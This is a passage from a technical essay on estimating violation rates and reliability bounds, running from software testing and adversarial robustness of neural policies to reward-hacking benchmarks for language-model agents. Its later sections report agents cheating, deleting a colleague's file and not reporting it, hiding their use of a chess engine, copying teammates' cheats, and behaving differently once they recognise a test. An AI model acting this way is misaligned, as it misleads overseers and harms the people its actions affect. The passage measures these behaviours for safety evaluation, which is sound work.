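*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) supports this argument for ordinary software. Bishop considers a program that starts with N faults and goes through T tests, with each fault fixed as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it goes unnoticed for T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^T. This is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718, because testers find frequent faults early and rare faults seldom cause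 failures. The program's failure probability per test is therefore below N/(eT).

To adapt this limit to a new use, Bishop assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the program runs. The limit then changes by a factor of

sum over parts of (share of the code) × (how often the part runs in the new use / how often it ran in testing)

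Take a program with a common part and two branches, all of equal length. If 99% of test runs took one branch and real runs split evenly, the factor is (1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01)/3, or about 17. If test runs split evenly and 99% of real runs take one branch, the factor is (1 + 0.99/0.5 + 0.01/0.5)/3, or exactly 1, so the change in use does not affect the limit. Bishop notes that loops, subroutines and dependent decisions make such balanced testing hard to achieve in most real programs.

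The factor of 1 is an average over possible fault locations. If the fault is in the branch that becomes more frequently used, the limit nearly doubles.

The same reasoning applies to a violation rate. If every input in the region is equally likely to be a violation, the expected deployment rate equals the uniform rate whatever the deployment distribution is. But training can make the deployment rate lower or higher than the uniform rate. A policy gets more practice in common situations and may make fewer mistakes there, but in the example of the points on a square, the hardest inputs were also the most common. Without knowing more, a tester can treat the uniform rate as a reasonable first guess at the deployment rate, but not as a limit on it.

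A proof that the policy never breaks the rule in the region avoids the problem, because it holds for every distribution on that region. When violations do exist, a vendor can publish separate rates for different parts of the region. Suppose the region has four equal parts with violation rates of 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 3.9%, which average 1%. If inputs are spread evenly within each part, operators can calculate their own rates without running the policy again. An operator whose inputs fall in these parts 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the time gets a rate of 0.086%. Another, with shares of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, gets 2.36%. Under the same assumption, no operator's rate can exceed 3.9%.

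Dividing the inputs into smaller parts makes it more plausible that they are spread evenly within each part, but each part needs its own samples. If the vendor has a map of boxes proved safe or unsafe, an operator can weight those boxes directly, as Boetius and colleagues do for non-uniform distributions.

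## Does a small violation rate protect against attackers and worst cases?

An operator who weights violations by how often inputs occur in use assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Someone who can control the policy's inputs and knows one that causes a violation can make the policy break its rule every time, whether violations fill a tenth of the input region or a billionth.

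An attacker may find such an input quickly. If an ACAS Xu network had a violation rate of one in a billion, an attacker with a copy of it could find a violation by random guessing in about ten minutes on average, at the speed Marzari and colleagues measured. Most attacks on neural networks are much faster than guessing because they use the network's gradient, which shows how to change each input to favour the wrong output. A low rate helps mainly against an attacker who has to guess on the live system. At a rate of one in a million, 1,000 random attempts have a 0.1% chance of success.

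Ordinary software can cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose a planning program compares 10,000 manoeuvres and picks the one that a learned model scores highest. If the model wrongly scores 0.1% of manoeuvres above every good one, about ten of the 10,000 will have such a score, and the program will almost certainly pick one of them. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) describes a similar weakness in randomized algorithms, whose guarantees often assume independent inputs. Those guarantees can fail when an algorithm's outputs influence its later inputs, whether in an attack or in normal use.

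### How close the nearest failure is

Many attackers can make only small changes to an input, so it matters how far the nearest failure is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, related this distance to the failure rate under random noise. Take an input that a model handles correctly, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. Suppose the failures fill everything beyond a flat border, as they do for a linear model. Only the part of the noise that points towards the border matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies fail, the distance from the original input to the border is

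d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the border is 3.09σ away.

A typical noisy copy is much farther from the original than that, because the changes to all n values add up to a distance of about σ√n. For n = 1,000, this is 31.6σ. The noise moves the input ten times as far as an attacker would need to move it, but almost always in a direction that doesn't lead to a failure.

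Lowering the failure rate moves the border surprisingly little. Cutting the failure rate under noise from one in a thousand to one in a billion moves the border from about 3σ to 6σ away, so an attacker needs a change only about twice as large.

The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. An ACAS Xu network has only five, so a typical noisy copy is about 2.2σ away, closer than the border at 3.09σ. This geometry is therefore a much greater concern for policies that use camera images than for those with a handful of inputs.

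The border of a neural network isn't flat, so 3.09σ is only an estimate of the distance to the nearest failure. If all the failures lay outside a sphere around the input, a 0.1% failure rate in 1,000 dimensions would put the nearest one almost 34σ away. Ford and colleagues tested the estimate on image classifiers by comparing the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies failed with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, the results were close to what a flat border predicts. One network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. When any wrong label counted, the attack found an error at 0.024.

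The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far away the nearest failure can be, whatever shape the set of failures has, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original input. If 0.1% of the copies fail, at least half of all copies lie within 3.09σ of a failure. The original input can be farther from a failure than its noisy copies are. Ford and colleagues found one network for handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small attacks without making fewer errors in noise.

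### Adversarial inputs in reinforcement learning

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) counted violations to study how small input changes affect trained policies. Their "adversarial rate" is a violation rate, which they also broke down by part of the input region to map the weak areas. They then started the policies near the violating inputs and measured how often the policies collided.

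One set of policies moved across a grid with obstacles. Each policy received its position, with an error of up to half a cell, and sensor readings showing which neighbouring cells contained obstacles. The rule was never to move towards a detected obstacle, so the position error should have made no difference. A second set controlled a simulated robot using 15 laser readings and two inputs for the goal. The table gives the ranges across policies trained from different random seeds. PPO and TD3 are common training algorithms.

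| Task | Training | Collisions in ordinary runs | Adversarial rate | Collisions near violating inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Robot | PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Robot | TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The 25 grid policies had no collisions in about 120,000 actions each. If the inputs in those runs had been spread evenly over the region, a violation rate of 0.05% would have produced about 60 violations per policy. The policies therefore seem to have rarely encountered the inputs where they fail in ordinary runs, and an attacker who could steer them to those inputs would have caused collisions.

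Corsi and colleagues conclude that formal verification finds adversarial inputs that extensive random testing misses. But their random tests were ordinary runs of the policies. At a violation rate of 0.05%, sampling inputs uniformly from the region would have found a violation about once in 2,000 draws. Their results therefore mostly show the benefit of testing outside the states a policy usually visits. Verification would have a clearer advantage at much lower violation rates.

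The higher collision rates didn't arise because the starting states were especially difficult in general. Corsi and colleagues started four other policies from the same states, near one robot policy's violating inputs, and these collided in only 1–3% of runs, about as often as usual. This suggests that an attacker needs information about the particular policy in use, and that a map of one policy's violations won't protect another.

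Retraining can also make a map out of date. The weak areas moved noticeably between versions of the same grid policy saved 20 training updates apart. Larger networks had higher adversarial rates on average. On the robot task, the rate rose from 1.69% with two layers of 32 neurons to 4.59% with six layers of 256, although individual policies of the same size varied widely.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues describes a later method, PT-LiRPA, which combines a verifier's linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning. It calculates an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action near a given state, without assuming a particular kind of noise. This makes the check practical for larger policies, but an attacker could still exploit any violations within that limit.

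### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can rule out every failure within a certain distance of an input if the developer changes how the model makes decisions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a "smoothed" version of an ordinary classifier. To classify an input, the smoothed version adds Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the original classifier on each one and returns the most common answer. A robot's policy could use the same method to choose between driving forward and turning.

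Suppose that at most 0.1% of the noisy copies of an input vote for the wrong answer. An attacker who changes the input by a distance d also shifts all its noisy copies by d, which may increase the share of wrong votes. The proof works out which arrangement of failures would make this share grow fastest. It is a flat border 3.09σ away, at right angles to the attacker's change. For any other arrangement, the share grows no faster, so

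share of wrong votes ≤ Φ(d/σ − 3.09)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. The limit is 1.8% at a distance of σ, 13.8% at 2σ and 50% at 3.09σ. No change smaller than 3.09σ can therefore give the wrong answer a majority. In general, if at least a share p of the votes go to one answer and p is above 50%, the smoothed model gives that answer everywhere within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

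The formula of Ford and colleagues gives the same distance. With a 0.1% failure rate under noise, the original model probably has a failure about 3.09σ away, while the smoothed model has none closer than that.

The exact value of p is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share, with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the guaranteed radius is only 3.81σ. If a million copies all agreed, it would be 4.35σ.

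More noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the input harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and on 49% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and on 12% it was right with a guaranteed radius of at least 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels.

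The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so the deployed system has to hold a vote for every decision. With 100 copies, a vote took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. A robot would need a safe action for these cases, and an attacker could cause them deliberately with changes slightly smaller than the guaranteed radius. The 99.9% confidence applies to each guarantee separately.

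### Proof from a grid of tests

Testing a finite number of points can also prove that a whole region is safe if there is a known limit on how fast the model's outputs change. Let m(x) be the score of the best permitted action minus the score of the forbidden one, so the policy obeys the rule wherever m(x) is positive. Suppose someone has proved that m changes by at most L times the largest change in any single input. The tester then chooses test points so that every point in the region is within a distance r of one of them in each input. If

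m(x) > L · r at every test point

then m is positive everywhere in the region, and the rule has no violations there.

Suppose a network has five inputs between 0 and 1, and each test point covers a distance of 0.01 on either side in every input. Each point then covers a width of 0.02, so the grid needs 50 values per input, or 50⁵ = 312.5 million points. A network as fast as the ACAS Xu ones could run these in about three minutes. With nine inputs, the same spacing needs about 2 × 10^15 points, which would take 37 years.

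Finding a useful value of L is often the harder part. Running the network on more points can't prove an upper limit on L, because the output might change sharply between them. A limit calculated from the network's weights is valid, but Cohen and colleagues note that such limits tend to be very loose for complex networks. If the true value of L is 10 and the proved limit is 1,000, the margin m must be more than 10 at every test point instead of more than 0.1, so a safe policy may fail the test.

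Smoothing avoids this problem because the added noise limits how fast the votes can change. If p is the share of votes for the safe answer, then Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the earlier five-input grid, every point is within 0.01 × √5, or 0.0224, of a test point, which is 0.447σ when σ is 0.05. The safe answer therefore keeps its majority at every point if it gets more than 67.3% of the votes at every test point.

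Sampling can establish this for all 312.5 million points at once. To keep the total chance of error below 0.1%, the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of error at each point to about 3 in a trillion. If every vote is unanimous, 67 noisy copies per point are enough. That takes 21 billion network runs, or about 3.5 hours at ACAS Xu speed. The tester could then say with 99.9% confidence that the smoothed policy has no violations anywhere in the region.

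### The dispute over probabilistic robustness

Researchers disagree about whether most models need guarantees this strong. "Adversarial robustness" means that no small change to an input makes the model fail. "Probabilistic robustness" is the share of random small changes that don't make it fail, so it is a safe rate around one input. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary when nobody is attacking the system. He treats adversarial robustness as a security concern and argues that safety and reliability only require the risk to stay below an acceptable threshold.

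This argument works if the tester knows how inputs vary in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that testers rarely know this and that the uniform or Gaussian noise they usually choose is only illustrative. They tested an image classifier with changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. On images it originally classified correctly, it stayed correct 99.3% of the time under uniform noise but only 6.3% under attack. They then trained a program to look for the most harmful noise distribution. When the noise couldn't depend on the image, the classifier stayed correct 91.1% of the time, so random noise could cause an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 0.7% for uniform noise.

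Wang and colleagues prove that the worst distribution gives a result between the two kinds of robustness:

adversarial robustness ≤ robustness under the worst distribution ≤ probabilistic robustness

If every distribution is possible, the worst one puts all its probability on changes that cause a failure whenever such changes exist, so the result equals adversarial robustness.

The paper presents its estimate as conservative, but it may still be too optimistic. Noise that can depend on the image should be able to do at least as much harm as noise that can't. Yet the most harmful distribution the paper's program found left 95.0% correct when the noise could depend on the image, and 91.1% when it couldn't. The program therefore missed the worst image-dependent distribution, so its result isn't a safe lower limit on accuracy.

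Another argument for probabilistic robustness is that protecting against the worst case reduces ordinary performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls adversarial training overly conservative and proposes making models robust to most changes instead of all. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods across 229 models. The table shows its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 3% of the brightness range.

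| Training | Correct without noise | Still correct under random noise | Correct under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| With attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training with attacks usually gives probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. However, the column for random noise counts only images that the model got right without noise. Multiplying the first two columns shows that the model trained with noise is right on 93.3% of all noisy images, compared with 83.5% for the one trained with attacks. An operator who expects only mild noise would therefore get fewer errors from the model trained with noise. When the noise is four times as strong, that model is right on only 66.4% of images, compared with 79.5% for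 the one trained with attacks.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on attacks but give the most extreme ones less weight. They report that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

These results measure the drawbacks of training for robustness. They don't measure the time needed to prove it, which rose from three minutes to 37 years in the grid example with four more inputs. Even the model trained with attacks failed on more than half of the images under a strong attack.

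The case for requiring zero failures is strongest in security. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) describes the field's usual assumption that attackers are powerful and strategic, so a system must withstand even the most damaging attack. The classifier's drop from 99.3% accuracy under noise to 6.3% under attack supports this view.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on which inputs they can produce. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found 90% fewer adversarial errors on a controlled image-classification problem when the attack was restricted to realistic inputs. Someone who can only move objects in front of a robot's camera may therefore find far fewer failures than someone who can edit the image's pixels, but may still find some.

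A proof has a similar limit, because it covers only the changes it assumes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that guarantees for small pixel changes are unlikely to cover a rotated image, and that users may drop other protections because they trust the guarantee too much. They also note that a guarantee can apply to a wrong answer, since it only shows that nearby inputs get the same answer. That last problem is less serious for a safety specification, which defines the forbidden outputs. For example, a proof that the robot won't drive forward anywhere in a region can't certify the wrong action by mistake.

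*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that no finite number of samples can verify that the share of failures around an input is below a chosen limit. This is true if "verify" means certainty, but samples can still support such a limit with a statistical bound.

Catastrophic harm is another reason to demand zero failures, although the billion-hour requirement for airliners is itself a rate. Random testing can't demonstrate a rate that low, so a proof may be useful even where the rules allow a few failures.

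Guarantees for individual inputs don't remove the need for statistics either, because developers can check only some of the inputs a model will receive. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of inputs with a guarantee varies more between training seeds than it improves with most new methods. Models with an above-average share on one test set may not keep that advantage on another. The 49% that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet comes from 500 images, so its margin of sampling error is about six percentage points at 99% confidence.

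## What do violation rates show about language-model agents?

A language-model agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out by writing text, running commands and reading the results. Its inputs are texts, which have no natural volume. The model reads them as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 7 × 10^46 inputs of ten tokens. Almost all of these are gibberish, so the share of all texts on which the model breaks a rule would be useless to an operator. Exact proof methods that need hours for a network of 300 neurons can't handle models with billions of weights, or the computer systems that agents act on.

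Testers choose a set of tasks, run the agent several times on each and count the runs that contain a violation. The count depends on which tasks they chose and on chance, because the agent can act differently each time it gets the same task.

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing such rates for "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a loophole to get a good result without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

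The violation rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

The low figures are based on very few events. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios means that the 25 rates add up to 20%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so one cheating run out of five in a single scenario would produce that average. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

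As with robot tests that reuse the same starting states, more repeats of the same scenarios add little if an agent always cheats in some and never in others. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest has a rate of 4%. As evidence about other scenarios, however, this is one case of cheating in 25 trials, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.1% to 20%. Even an agent that never cheats in the 25 might cheat in up to 11% of other scenarios, at 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that the 25 are a random sample from some wider set, but Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

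The scenarios are much better suited to comparing models, since every model faces the same ones. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The average doesn't give the rate for a particular company's work, because it weights every scenario equally, while the company's agents may spend most of their time on tasks that resemble only one scenario, or none.

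Violation rates also depend on task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. Closing simple loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A low rate can therefore be due as much to the design of the environment as to the agent.

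Agents that work in teams need their own tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each of 256 agents had a 2% chance of cheating unprompted, at least one almost certainly would, and the others could then copy it.

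### The wording of the rule

A robot's specification defines a violation exactly, but for a language-model agent, the tester has to decide what counts as cheating, and the agent has to infer it from the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five runs.

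Five runs is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. At 95% confidence, the rate was at least 86% with the first prompt and at most 45% with the second. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count those tools as part of its ability. Whether or not Hoang is right, the failure to disclose the engine is concerning.

Explicit rules sometimes have a weaker effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. Four models cheated more when told not to, but some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs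 per prompt.

The study's cheating rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, but only 41.5% of runs succeeded, so successful runs with cheating made up 15.4% of all runs. The 33.0% figure is higher than this, presumably because it includes cheating that didn't lead to success.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Reading thousands of long transcripts takes people too much time, so testers usually have another language model judge whether each run contains a violation. Write p for the true violation rate, s for the share of violations that the judge catches and f for the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Then:

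reported rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs will report a rate of 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.09%. That is almost eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is a real violation. The same judge distorts high rates far less. If half of all runs contain violations, it reports 45.5%.

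A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for p. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89, which gives back 0.1%. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so small errors in either one have a large effect. Let r be the reported rate over n runs. If the tester measured f on m₀ clean runs and s on m₁ known violations, then approximately

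standard error of p = √( r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f)

With 10,000 judged runs, 1,000 clean runs for measuring f and 100 known violations for measuring s, the three terms contribute 0.12, 0.35 and 0.003 percentage points. The combined standard error is 0.37 points, nearly four times the true rate, so the corrected estimate will often be negative. Reducing the second contribution alone to 0.02 points would take about 310,000 human-checked clean runs.

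Checking only the flagged runs takes much less work. The judge flags about 109 of the 10,000 runs, and a person who reads those finds about 9 real violations. Dividing by s, the share of real violations that the judge flags, gives an estimate of 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The person's check removes the wrong flags, but the estimate still depends on how many violations the judge missed.

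The US standards agency NIST followed this approach when it searched old test records for cheating. People reviewed every case it reported, and NIST describes its figures as what its tool detected, since the tool could have missed others. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model judge whose misses AISI measured on examples of cheating that people had found. AISI calls its results lower-bound estimates, which is correct if the judge wrongly flags hardly any clean runs. The judge in the worked example misses a tenth of violations, but its count is still far too high because it wrongly flags clean runs.

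The measured value of s can also be too favourable. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating in programming tasks. If testers measure s on clear cases, they will overestimate how many subtle ones the judge catches. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by building into its tasks loopholes that a program can monitor. The resulting rate covers only those loopholes, and an agent could still find others.

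### Rare answers to the same question

Testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that it gives only some of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000 randomly sampled answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

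Judge errors could inflate these figures, because each of the 10,000 answers could be wrongly flagged. If a judge wrongly flagged one clean answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to produce harm on 63% of requests. The lower result for Olmo suggests that this judge is more accurate, because an error rate above about one in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have produced more than Olmo's 17.9%. If the judge is equally accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74% is real.

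Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by importance sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. To make the copy, they compute the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and on safe examples, and add it to that activity as the model writes. They reweight the copy's harmful answers by how likely the original model is to give them, relative to the copy. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the plain estimates used 10,000 answers per request, so the comparison can't test the method on probabilities much below one in 10,000.

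The study also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor predictor of how often users will see harmful answers.

### Forecasting the worst of many questions

A company may test 1,000 questions before release and receive 100,000 similar ones afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest-risk questions in the smaller group to predict those in the larger one. They first estimate each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These estimates are informative even if no answer in the test was a violation.

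Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. It fits them to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Suppose the top 1% of questions have probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, when n grew tenfold. The next two steps give exponents of 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

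This formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It holds only for Gumbel-type tails, one of three standard types, and only once n is large enough. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as later ones, an assumption that fails if users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically generated questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The table compares the method's average errors, in powers of ten, with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

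| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one violation, from 1,000 questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

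Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A smaller test counted any answer that contained a key word, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many questions as the test set, while a popular model receives billions.

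### Rare outputs across random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a model produces a given output on random inputs. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random Python code or Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. A "violation" occurred when a chosen token was the model's most likely next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then had 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

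Two of their methods use importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients towards inputs that favour the chosen token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't search for such inputs. It works as follows:

1. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the internal state from which the model calculates its output.
2. It splits each state into two parts, one in a direction that favours the chosen token and one containing everything else.
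3. It combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states.
4. It reports the share of those states that would produce the token.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is right on average only if the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the decomposition. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for inputs that produce a given output. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse, then finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible. But the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because all codes are about equally likely.

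The ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, and that the decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. It was less biased overall, but its estimates were sometimes far too low because its assumed distribution of states didn't match the real one. They conclude that a tester who is most worried about underestimates may prefer the decomposition.

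Newer work studies full answers again. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes the unsafe copy by changing the model's weights, while *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and uses more of its samples on promising half-finished answers.

These methods estimate violation rates but can't bound them with certainty. Plain sampling gives a statistical bound. If 2,995 runs on randomly drawn tasks produce no violations, and the judge makes no mistakes, the violation rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Importance sampling gives a comparable bound only if no single answer can have a huge weight. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the unsafe copy at every token. With an equal mix, each token can multiply the weight by at most 2, but over 100 tokens the weight can still reach 2^100, or about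 10^30. A harmful answer that the unsafe copy almost never writes could therefore account for most of the true probability of a violation without appearing in the sample.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations all assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats the test as a simulation and takes risks it would avoid in real use.

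Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a UK safety evaluation. Whether such agents would do the same in ordinary use depends partly on whether they treated the test as real. If a newer model attacked less often than its predecessor but stated more often that it was being tested, it might have become safer or better at recognizing tests, and the lower attack rate alone couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

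A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is only a partial solution. A better experiment changes only one clue. For example, a tester could give an agent the same task with and without a statement that the target is a real company. If the attack rate falls when the statement is included, the agent had probably been treating the target as fictional. If the rate doesn't fall, the agent may simply not have believed the statement.

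Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for a model that behaves well only in tests. The tester would define a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real situation some probability, however small, and estimate the chance that the model takes a catastrophic action on an input drawn from it. That chance could be far below one in a billion, the lowest probability their experiments reached with single tokens and four-layer models. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be so strict that the model could never meet it by accident, because even a false alarm rate of one in a billion would hide real catastrophes that are rarer than that.

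## How should a violation rate inform a deployment decision?

The required precision of a violation rate depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two half-trained policies only needs to know which has the lower rate, and a wrong choice wastes some training time. A developer can also use violations to find where to retrain a policy, even without knowing how often they would occur in use.

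An operator who wants to let a policy run unsupervised needs much stronger evidence. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of driverless cars with tests of ordinary software. Testers looking for faults can choose any inputs, but testers deciding whether to release a program usually draw inputs as they occur in use. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer, because many faults almost never cause a failure.

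### From a rate to expected harm

Suppose a warehouse robot's policy completes 30,000 simulated runs without a violation. By the zero-violation formula, its per-run violation probability is below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If the operator's robots make 10,000 runs a day, this limit allows an average of one violation a day. A monitor that catches 90% of violations in time reduces the average to 0.1 a day, or about 37 a year. If one in 100 of the uncaught violations injures someone, the limit allows one injury about every 2.7 years. In general:

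expected harm per day = runs per day × per-run violation probability × share the monitor misses × average harm per uncaught violation

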